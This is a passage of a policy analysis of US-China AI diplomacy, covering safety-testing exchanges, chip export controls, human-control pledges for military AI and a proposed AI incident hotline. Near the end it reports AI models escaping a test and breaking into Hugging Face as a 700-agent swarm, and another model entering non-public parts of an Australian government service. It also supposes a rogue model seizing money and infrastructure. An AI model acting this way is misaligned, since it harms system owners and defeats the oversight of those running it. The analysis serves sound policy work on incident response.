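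McGuire and Singer disagree about what the talks can achieve now. McGuire thinks Beijing must first fall further behind. Singer argues that the recognition of extreme risks "is no longer one-sided", so useful work can begin at once. He would start with how to test models before release. Specialists could compare how they organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses.

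He would also limit what the two sides share. Neither should explain how it prompts models to reveal sensitive data, or hand over specialised biological knowledge that could increase the danger. He wants the US government to work closely with AI companies so that officials don't give away trade secrets by accident, but to remember that the companies have their own interests.

An exchange of testing methods requires neither concessions on chips nor inspections, so McGuire's objection about verification mostly doesn't apply. Singer's plan does depend on Beijing sending people who can discuss tests, and he offers no way to make it do so. The exchange also wouldn't stop China from building a dangerous model after testing it. Still, his plan requires the least of both governments, and they could try it without deciding whether McGuire or Mallaby is right.

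### Licences without many buyers

The Trump administration relaxed one chip control in January 2026, when it approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. In May it cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 each. According to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*, Nvidia may send China no more than half as many H200s as it sells in the United States, buyers must certify that the chips are not for military use, and the US government receives 25 percent of the revenue.

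None of these conditions concerns AI safety. Washington asked for money and a promise about military use, but it did not ask the buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities, for example. Trump said on his way home that he and Xi had discussed both the H200 and AI guardrails, but nothing in the terms suggests that he traded one for the other.

The concession has meant little so far. AsiaOne reported that in November Bessent described "a paucity of orders" from China, which he attributed to the country's efforts to build its own chips. He thought those efforts were probably many years behind. If Chinese companies pass up the H200, Washington would have to offer something better to get a safety commitment, and Bessent credits Trump with a "very firm line" against that.

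### The quarrel over Kimi K3

In July, Michael Kratsios, a technology adviser to Trump, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). A White House official also alleged that the company had trained K3 on banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's chief executive disputed this (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*).

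Independent researchers were not convinced by the distillation claim. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, found that several noted the lack of evidence and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Outsiders have trouble judging such a claim because Anthropic holds the best evidence, the record of who sent which questions to Claude.

If Moonshot did use banned chips, stricter enforcement could widen the gap, as McGuire forecasts, but if it relied on distillation, chip controls alone would not be enough. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a safeguard that Anthropic has since added to its products. It stops users from altering earlier parts of a conversation, which is a method of extracting a model's reasoning. Companies can take such steps without an agreement between governments.

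One commentator warned in July that a reflexive crackdown on Chinese models could undo progress in the safety talks. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) added that Hugging Face had used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM 5.2, in its defence against the OpenAI break-in. By mid-October, Zhou found, Washington had not used the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign companies, to punish any Chinese open-weight developer for distillation. Within a week, however, it had ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI and imposed sanctions on five Chinese firms linked to a former Google engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. China's commerce ministry was protesting against both steps when it asked Washington to make good use of the dialogue.

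### Beijing writes its own controls

On 16 October, three weeks after the Washington summit, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Yang (2026) reported in *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* that Beijing had been considering such limits since at least July, so the draft was not simply a reply to American moves that autumn. The commerce ministry called the proposal routine and said it was not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

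Rong Zhihui (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, explains the thresholds. A large model's core technology would need a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world

Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all pass the size threshold. But the draft exempts technology that is already public, including open-weight releases. Of the three, it would affect ERNIE 5.0 most, because Baidu has kept that model closed. Foreigners could still use any of them through apps and websites.

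According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse. One of them, a ban on exporting AI tools that generate and alter malicious code, fits that aim well. Washington also wants to keep such tools from criminals, so the two governments could usefully exchange information on this.

Most of the draft seems intended to protect Chinese know-how. A foreign company would need Beijing's permission to buy the technology behind a closed Chinese model, but a criminal could still download Kimi K3. Rong traces the policy partly to Manus, a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta. Beijing blocked the sale in April.

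The draft also gives Beijing something to trade in the bargaining over technology exports, which until now has mostly concerned what Washington would release. Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist, saw the draft as a sign that the trade truce is fragile and warned that Washington might retaliate, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026).

### The remote-access rule

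A month later the Commerce Department moved against one of the loopholes on McGuire's list, renting American chips in foreign data centres. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters need a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip speed. That equals roughly 750 H200s, a small fraction of what a frontier developer uses.

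The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American-owned buyers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

Bessent's Treasury Department leads the AI talks with China and also helped write the newest limit on Chinese AI. According to a press release from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

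China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Both ministries said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed, but neither said which promise they thought Washington had broken. The September announcements on the AI dialogue contain no promise about chips.

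### Separate subjects, same negotiators

Washington has largely kept chips out of the terms of the safety talks. Its proposal for an incident channel did not mention them, and it tightened chip controls just before a summit at which it hoped to advance the dialogue. Beijing has linked the two subjects in its statements but partly separated them in practice. Two days after denouncing the remote-access rule, it hosted Trump as planned, and Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety. There is no public evidence that either government has withheld a specific safety measure to get a better deal on chips, or made concessions on chips to get a safety measure.

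The separation is fragile because the same senior officials handle both subjects and adjust the controls to suit the wider relationship. Trump suggested in November that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If Washington delays chip restrictions to protect the relationship, Beijing has reason to think that threatening the relationship, including the AI dialogue, might win further delays.

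The two governments do not need to bargain over chips to agree on incident warnings and shared testing methods, and they would probably get more done if they left chips out of those talks. A limit on how powerful models may become, however, would largely be a limit on computing power, so each government would want to know how many chips the other had and what it was doing with them.

The February deadline will test how far the two governments can keep AI safety talks separate from chip controls. Some Chinese companies may lose access to rented chips around the time officials should be working out how the incident channel operates. If Beijing refuses to meet until Washington grants the licences, it will have made safety part of the chip dispute. If the specialists meet anyway, McGuire will have some evidence that talks can continue under pressure, but not yet that pressure makes them more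 productive.

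## What do the pledges of human control over weapons commit anyone to?

Two pledges from the leaders' meetings concern the use of AI in war. In Lima, Peru, in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Bessent reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in major military operations. Both governments published the Lima pledge, but China does not appear to have confirmed the Shenzhen one. No public evidence indicates that either pledge changed either military's plans.

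### Who published which words

The Lima pledge is one sentence long. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi endorsed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported at the time that an official Chinese summary also included the nuclear point. In October 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV repeated both points in Chinese, in almost the same words, so Beijing doesn't seem to think the pledge lapsed when Biden left office.

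Sullivan told reporters in Lima that the United States and China had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). USIP more precisely called it the first time China had done so, because Washington had made the same promise on its own two years earlier.

The Shenzhen understanding has no official text. Bessent described it on television in three ways, which AsiaOne quotes:

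- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These promises cover different decisions. A rule requiring human involvement in any military decision an AI system makes would cover a drone choosing its route. A rule about launching major operations would apply only once, at the start, so a commander who had ordered a bombing campaign could let software choose the targets for weeks. The Reuters report that AsiaOne carried also mentions "other safeguards" without describing them. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

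No Chinese official or state news outlet appears to have confirmed a military pledge. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, briefed reporters at length on the evening of the summit and, by Xinhua's account, did not mention military AI. Xi's published remark about human control only weakly supports Bessent's account, because Wang had said much the same about AI in general to two American visitors in October, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

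Beijing published the nuclear pledge promptly in 2024, so its silence now is some evidence that it does not see Shenzhen as the same kind of commitment. But it may only want to settle the wording first.

### "Major", "involved" and everything before the decision

Neither government has said what makes a military operation "major". An invasion of Taiwan would qualify under any definition. Sinking a patrol boat, boarding a merchant ship or launching a cyberattack on a port might not, although any of these could start a war. A definition based on the number of troops or missiles would miss such small actions.

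"Involved" is just as loose. A person could be involved in a strike in at least four ways:

- An officer studies the evidence and orders the strike.
- An officer approves a strike that software has proposed.
- The software will strike unless an officer stops it in time.
- An officer switched the system on last month and set the rules it now follows.

Specialists usually say that a human is "in the loop" if the system needs a person's approval to act, and "on the loop" if the person can only intervene. Either arrangement would fit Bessent's phrase. "Control", the word Biden and Xi used, is stronger, since a person who merely watches a decision does not control it.

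Both pledges also concentrate on the final decision. Before that, AI can detect and identify a threat, choose possible targets and present options to a commander, while a human still gives the order. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls the nuclear consensus encouraging but warns that AI elsewhere in the system may give leaders false confidence in what they think they know. It says nuclear-armed states should also examine sensors, intelligence and conventional weapons, because all of these shape a leader's view of an attack.

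Militaries are likely to use AI first in nuclear tasks that the Lima pledge does not cover. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut et al., 2023), a study for the US State Department, predicted that the United States, Russia and China would probably all explore nuclear uses of AI as they looked for an advantage. A government could, for example, use AI to sort satellite images for signs of an enemy launch without letting it decide whether to launch the country's own weapons.

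### Six minutes to decide

Suppose a Chinese officer commands a battery of anti-ship missiles during a crisis over Taiwan. An AI system that combines radar, satellite images and intercepted radio traffic warns that an American destroyer is about to fire on his base, and recommends striking the ship first. If the warning is right, he has six minutes. His staff need one minute to bring him the alert, and he needs two to get permission from his superiors, which leaves three to decide.

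He asks whether anyone can confirm the warning. An analyst would need an hour to check the intercepted messages. The other screens in the command post show the same warning, but they draw on the same system. His superiors are looking at the same summary, and he approves the strike.

Humans were involved throughout, and one of them gave the order, so China would have kept any of Bessent's three versions of the promise. But the officer could do little except trust the machine or ignore it.

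Even a very accurate system could mislead an officer. A system might detect 99 percent of real preparations for an attack and wrongly raise the alarm over 1 percent of routine ship movements. In a tense month with 1,000 routine movements and one real preparation, it would produce about 11 alarms, 10 of them false. An officer who had heard only that the system was "99 percent accurate" might fire, whereas he would hesitate if he knew that most of its alarms were false.

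The destroyer's crew would have even less time once the missiles were in the air. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, noted that some shipboard defences do not require a human decision. Few people would want to forbid a ship from shooting down incoming missiles automatically, since a sailor may be too slow, but a rule that a human must take part in "any military decisions" would seem to do so. A rule limited to major operations would allow automatic fire, even at a passing aircraft that the system had mistaken for a missile.

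Suppose the fighting spreads and a similar system reports to one of the presidents that nuclear missiles are on their way. If he believes the report and orders a nuclear strike in return, he will have kept the Lima pledge, because he made the decision himself.

Human judgment can still matter a great deal. CNAS points out that it stopped some of the worst false alarms of the Cold War. In 1983, for instance, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. That expectation gave him a reason for doubt that was independent of the warning system. To protect this kind of judgment, a pledge would have to ensure that people have time and independent information as well as a role in the decision.

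### The Chinese ship

The US military came close to a smaller accident during its war with Iran. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Officials called off the operation after looking at the underlying intelligence, when aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board. One of CNN's four sources, all familiar with the episode, said it "almost started a war", according to Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

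People asked the question, circulated the report and sent the aircraft, though supporters of human control can fairly point out that people also caught the mistake. The Shenzhen understanding would have required nothing more of the people involved, and it might not have applied at all, since boarding one ship might not have counted as a major operation.

Better rules for checking intelligence would have helped at an earlier stage. CNN found that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying the systems' output. If analysts had been required to label AI-generated findings and confirm them from a separate source before anyone acted, they would probably have caught the mistake before passing it on.

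Target selection raises the same difficulty. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying one of the targets as a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Requiring a human to approve each target achieves little if too few trained people are available to check the targets.

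### What the two militaries already required

The Lima pledge on nuclear weapons was narrower than existing US policy because it covered only the decision to use them. Biden's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of American nuclear policy, committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends that commitment to at least some of the warnings and intelligence that reach the president.

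Britain and France joined the United States in promising human control that year. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) suggests that these declarations made Beijing less keen on a deal, because making the same promise could look like a concession to Washington, which had already made it to everyone without getting anything in return.

China said less publicly than the United States before Lima, but it does not seem to have been planning to give up human control either. CNAS found in 2022 that nuclear command in both countries still required a human decision. The Communist Party also keeps tight control over its nuclear forces, and its leaders have little apparent reason to hand that power to software.

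Warning systems are a more serious concern. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a move towards "early warning counterstrike", in which China would launch its missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads landed. A leader would have only minutes to decide whether to launch and would depend heavily on the system that reported the attack.

American rules on other weapons do not ban autonomy. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must review many such weapons before the military develops and fields them. Some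 defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in urgent cases.

The American approach depends more on holding a person responsible than on having one present when the weapon fires. NSCAI, a commission that advised the US government on AI and national security, wrote that a human "can and should be held accountable" for how any autonomous weapon behaves. A commander who sends out such a weapon is responsible for what it hits, even if he did not choose the target.

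China's position sounds stricter, but the ban it supports would prohibit almost nothing. In April 2018 its diplomats told a UN meeting in Geneva that they supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Under the definition they submitted, a weapon would have to meet all of five criteria: be lethal, operate without human control from start to finish, be impossible to switch off, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. Hardly any military would want a weapon it could not switch off. In 2022 China proposed distinguishing "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by a similar list of features, from "acceptable" ones, which states could use under the laws of war.

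Meanwhile, China has been investing in the technology. Kania (2020) described Chinese work on robotics, swarms, and weapons that Chinese sources call "autonomous" or "intelligentized", but found it hard to judge how sophisticated these weapons were.

The two countries also use different terms. Chinese participants in unofficial talks have begun to define "meaningful human control", a phrase their American counterparts do not use, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025). American officials prefer their directive's phrase, "appropriate levels" of judgment. A Chinese and an American general could both promise human involvement but disagree about whether humans are still involved an hour after launching a drone swarm.

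### Summits and votes

Since 2023, countries have tried to set common rules at a series of international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). None of the resulting documents is legally binding. The United States and China both signed at first, but both now stay out.

| Date | Document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action, first REAIM summit, The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
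| November 2023 | American-led political declaration on military AI | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| December 2023 | UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | Voted for | Abstained |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for action, second REAIM summit, Seoul | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| November 2024 | Lima statement on nuclear weapons | Affirmed | Affirmed |
| February 2026 | Declaration, third REAIM summit, A Coruña, Spain | Did not sign | Did not sign |
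| November 2026 | Shenzhen understanding | Reported by Bessent | No public confirmation |

The call to action in The Hague was vague enough for both governments to sign. The Seoul blueprint was more specific. It called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear weapons, much as the American policy did, and China declined to endorse it. Two months later Xi accepted the Lima wording, which leaves out "informing". China may have disliked other parts of the blueprint, or a process it did not lead. But the sequence suggests that China is more willing to promise human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons than to accept limits on AI in warning and intelligence.

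American policy then moved in the other direction. At the end of 2025, under Trump, the United States voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, though it had supported the one in 2023. In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present signed, but the United States and China refused. The Shenzhen understanding is therefore less likely to reflect a new American enthusiasm for rules on military AI.

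### Whether anybody changed plans

No public evidence shows that the United States or China cancelled, delayed or redesigned a weapon because of the Lima pledge. Neither government seems to have reported any talks on how to carry it out. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy to make the American military an "AI-first" force. According to Schuler, the strategy extends AI from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. This is compatible with the Lima pledge, which covers only nuclear weapons, but it shows that the Pentagon was moving toward wider use of AI in combat before Shenzhen.

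The Pentagon also resisted a limit much like the one Bessent later announced. It clashed with Anthropic in early 2026 partly because the company would not let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials may never have intended to build such weapons, but they wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and refused to let a supplier restrict them.

The treasury secretary made the announcement, but the Pentagon and the Chinese defence ministry would have to write the instructions for their forces. Neither appears to have published any, though it would be unfair to expect new weapons rules less than three weeks after Shenzhen.

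### A restatement or a foundation

McGuire called the Lima pledge "sensible and important" but thought it would be hard to repeat. He wrote that nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one", because the two countries would not both willingly give up the advantages of AI in any other military field. Bessent's announcement doesn't disprove that prediction, because a promise that a human will be involved in launching a major operation gives up no advantage that either military is known to want.

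The case for the pledges rests more on the future. Chinese scholars write about a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans about "hyperwar", when AI makes combat too fast for people to control. CNAS (2021) warned that militaries might then have to hand operations over to machines. A promise to keep humans in charge demands little today because neither government wants to give up that control, but keeping it could become a serious disadvantage if one side's automated forces began to outpace the other's human commanders. The promise is easier to agree on before that happens. Officials who opposed handing over control could also point to their own president's pledge.

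That argument works better for the Lima pledge than for the Shenzhen one. Both governments published the Lima pledge on nuclear weapons, and it concerns a single, identifiable decision. Beijing has never published the military promise from Shenzhen, so an official there can hardly appeal to it.

Even the nuclear pledge would need more work. Breaking Defense (2025) proposed that Trump and Xi bring in the other nuclear powers and tell their governments to work out how to implement and verify the pledge. They had an obvious opportunity in Shenzhen, where they held the first three-way summit with Vladimir Putin, whose country has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. The three leaders issued a "Peace Declaration", but Wang Yi's summary of it covered world peace and strategic stability between the major powers and did not mention AI or nuclear command.

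Washington and Beijing could also extend the pledge to warning systems without inspecting each other's command posts. Each could promise, for example, not to treat an AI system's warning as proof of a nuclear attack unless a separate sensor and a human analyst confirm it. Neither could check that the other was keeping the promise, but both would have good reason to keep it, since launching on a false alarm would bring nuclear retaliation.

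## Would a hotline for AI incidents work?

The Chinese officer with six minutes to decide about the American destroyer might have held his fire if Washington had told him that the information on his screen was wrong, but no existing line would have reached him in time. Calls on the Defense Telephone Link, which connects the two militaries, need 48 hours' notice, according to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. The incident channel that the two governments promised in September might be faster, but even a fast line may do little in a military crisis, because Beijing has often refused to talk during one. The channel is more likely to help with accidents at AI companies, but only if the companies find out what their models have done and tell their governments.

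Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the hotline as a confidence-building measure, a limited step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting either side's forces. She points out that it would not restrain AI development in either country and has no means of enforcement or verification. It should therefore be judged on whether it would prevent a misunderstanding.

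### From the accident to the reply

For a warning to help, somebody has to notice the accident, decide that the other government should know, and send a message. Officials at the other end then have to judge whether the message is true and act on it.

The governments have publicly agreed only that the channel should exist and that either side could use it. On 20 September, Bessent said Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). About two weeks later, after both governments had announced that they would establish the channel, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described it as a proposal Washington had yet to make. In remarks the Treasury released on 11 November, Bessent gave no start date or details of how officials would handle an alert, according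 to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*.

Detecting an incident comes first and may be the slowest step. Companies run the frontier models, so they or the victims will usually notice an accident before any official does. Neither government has said how it would find out. Karson and Koh describe the systems for reporting AI incidents inside both countries as underdeveloped, although China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. If a company needed three days to trace an attack to its own model and another day to inform Washington, a hotline that delivered the warning in one minute instead of an hour would save 59 minutes out of four days.

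Officials then need a threshold for reporting, and Bessent has described it in two ways. In September he spoke of incidents that could affect national security, and in November of serious incidents involving the reporting government's own models. If terrorists used a Chinese open-weight model to attack American hospitals, the September wording would clearly cover the attack. Under the November wording, Beijing would be the one to give the warning, even though American officials would know about the attack first.

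Neither government has named the people who would send and receive messages or listed what a warning must contain. The recipient would at least need to know when the incident began, which systems the model has reached, whether its developer can stop it, and what to look for in its own country.

Judging whether a message is true is harder, since a government that had attacked on purpose might also call the attack an accident. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by EconoTimes, that the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could still mistake a technical fault for an attack. Neither has publicly committed to replying to a message, or even to confirming that it has arrived.

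### Moscow's line and Beijing's lines

Washington and Moscow set up the first hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown them how slow ordinary diplomacy was. Soviet diplomats in Washington sent their telegrams through a Western Union messenger. Their ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled that the embassy could only pray the messenger wouldn't stop on the way to chat with a girl (Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*).

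The hotline was a teletype, which prints text, and not the red telephone many people imagine. Stokes and Cooper (2020) explain in *Thinking Strategically About Sino-American Crisis Management Mechanisms* that leaders did not have to rely on live interpreters and could read a message carefully before answering it. Washington and Moscow used the line dozens of times, including during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1971 they also agreed to use it to communicate about accidents with nuclear weapons, which is closer to what an AI channel would do. Ruhl cautions that nobody can measure how much such lines achieve, because most of the messages are secret and we can't observe what would have happened without the hotline.

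The United States and China have set up several hotlines since 1998, when they announced a secure link between their presidents. A military link followed in 2008. They announced one for space in 2015 and one for cybercrime in 2016, though by 2020 Stokes and Cooper thought hopes for the cybercrime line had collapsed. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) collects the best-known attempts to make contact in a crisis.

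| Year | What happened | What Beijing did |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | Jiang Zemin refused Bill Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | An American intelligence aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter | The foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador's call |
| 2016 | A Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledged American radio messages, then ignored them |
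| 2020 | Chinese officers feared an American attack before the US election | China's top general took a reassuring call from General Mark Milley |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan | American defence chiefs could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The US Navy shot down a Chinese balloon | The defence minister refused a call on the military link |

Karson and Koh write that a call on the presidential line went unanswered in 2001, while Freeman and McFarland describe the ambassador's long wait. Both accounts could be right if the Americans tried more than one route. Either way, a 12-hour delay would be too long for a government trying to stop a model that is spreading through its power grid.

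The space line is a less famous but more encouraging precedent. Before it existed, an American warning that two satellites might collide went from a military operations centre to the Pentagon, then to the State Department, the embassy in Beijing and finally a Chinese contact. Frank Rose, a State Department official, said in 2015 that the new line connected the American centre directly with a tracking institute in Beijing, so specialists could discuss technical dangers to both countries' satellites. Rose spoke soon after the line was created and was describing how it should work, so his account does not show that anyone used it well. But a warning about a runaway model is more like a warning about a satellite than a president's call about a bombed embassy.

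### Why Beijing leaves calls unanswered

Specialists disagree about the reasons, and their explanations lead to different designs.

On one account, Chinese leaders see American ships and aircraft near their coast as the cause of the danger, and dislike hotlines as a "seatbelt for speeders" that would let the Americans take more risks. Stokes and Cooper warn of a similar risk from the Chinese side, that Beijing might push its neighbours harder if it felt sure the US military would not escalate.

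Other analysts think Beijing wants to keep its opponent uncertain. Freeman and McFarland cite Chinese strategists who describe a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain bargaining power, which a quick, reassuring phone call would waste. Some Chinese scholars instead emphasise China's military weakness. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were military equals, while China is still the weaker side and cannot be as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua says Beijing puts secrecy and the ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance.

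A simpler explanation is that the officials who answer the phone don't have permission to speak. China's top leaders decide collectively, which can take days, and a junior official who talked to Americans in the meantime might be accused of foreign influence.

The need for permission could explain the 12 hours in 2001, but it doesn't fully explain the deliberate refusal in 2023, when the defence ministry said publicly that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. Chinese officers listened during the 2020 call because they thought an attack might be coming and wanted to hear about American intentions. In 1999 and 2023, by contrast, Washington was trying to calm a government that was already angry about something the Americans had done.

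This suggests that Beijing would accept warnings that help it protect itself. It would be less likely to answer a call when American officials wanted to explain themselves, or during a confrontation over Taiwan. The complaint about speeders could also apply to AI. The Party already blames American companies for racing, and it could see the channel as a way for them to keep racing and apologise afterwards.

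### The designs on offer

Ruhl proposed an AI hotline in June 2024, weeks after the Geneva talks. The two governments could build a new line or agree to discuss AI incidents on existing ones. He wanted it to cover both military systems and civilian frontier models. In one of his examples, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military tells the Chinese military that the drone's actions are unintended. In another, China learns that a model in a third country is accumulating money on stock markets and trying to enter critical infrastructure, and calls Washington for help.

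Under Ruhl's plan, the agreement could also require notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled weapons. This part is the least likely to be adopted, because both governments treat such information as a competitive secret and the Trump administration has resisted measures that might slow American companies.

Karson and Koh, of the research institute IAPS, propose a narrower hotline that would be voluntary and carry only technical facts about an incident. Officials would raise accusations and deliberate state attacks through other channels. They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and "requires an urgent large-scale response". A model whose performance slowly gets worse would not count.

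Karson and Koh would also have civilians run the line, because Beijing tends to cut military contacts first when it is displeased. The State Department would lead on the American side, with help from CAISI, the government centre that tests frontier models with their developers. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. Karson and Koh hope that the regulator could pass a warning to specialists without first sending it up the political chain. If Freeman and McFarland are right about how Chinese officials treat foreign contacts, they are being optimistic. The plan would also have to change to fit the present talks, because Bessent and He Lifeng lead them and neither runs any of these four bodies.

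Godek and Elmgren, also writing for IAPS, make notification one of four tasks for a standing dialogue. The others are to agree on definitions, exchange routine information and review each incident afterwards. Company representatives would join the technical groups, which would help with detection. Military accidents would go through the existing defence channels, with some adaptation. The reviews would be useful because after a false alarm the two sides could find out what had misled them before the next one. But the plan requires regular meetings, and the governments have had trouble holding even one.

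The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, is more concerned with whether the equipment would survive. IST's *CATALINK China* (2024) recommends a secure, resilient communications system that would include countries beyond the United States and China. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argued in IST's *Before the first AI crisis* (September 2026) that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before an emergency. Karson and Koh agree and want officials to exchange routine messages so that the line stays in use. Lucy Luo, now at the Carnegie Endowment, has also studied whether a US-China AI hotline is feasible, according to her Carnegie profile, *Lucy Luo*.

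The sharpest disagreement is over military systems. Ruhl would include them because a malfunctioning drone could start a war. Karson and Koh would leave them out to protect the civilian line from military disputes. Their approach looks more practical for a first attempt, but it leaves the most dangerous accidents to the military link, which Beijing has repeatedly declined to use.

### The July break-in, step by step

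Much of the sequence of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is public, so it is a good test of how these designs would have worked if the incident channel had already been open. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that OpenAI's models worked as a swarm of 700 agents.

For the first few days, Washington would have had nothing to send over a hotline, because OpenAI had not yet traced the attack to its own test. American officials could at most have known about an unexplained hack on a private company, and governments don't warn their rivals about every such hack.

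The first chance to send a useful warning came when OpenAI recognised the models as its own. The company would then have had to tell a federal agency immediately, and that agency would have had to know who ran the hotline. At this point, a rule requiring companies to report escaped models within hours would have helped Beijing more than any improvement to the hotline.

The wording would have determined whether the incident qualified. It meets the first half of Karson and Koh's definition, since the models behaved unexpectedly and broke into someone's property. It probably does not meet the second half, because one company's security team could handle the intrusion without an urgent large-scale response. Bessent's "serious incident" could cover it, but an official who wanted to avoid embarrassment could say it did not. With an agreed list of behaviours that always require a warning, nobody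 would have had to argue about how serious it was.

Another OpenAI accident is a reason to prefer such a list. In June, during internal training and evaluation, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. A definition based on damage would probably exclude this incident. But if the service had belonged to China's health ministry, Beijing would have wanted to know at once that the intrusion was not American espionage.

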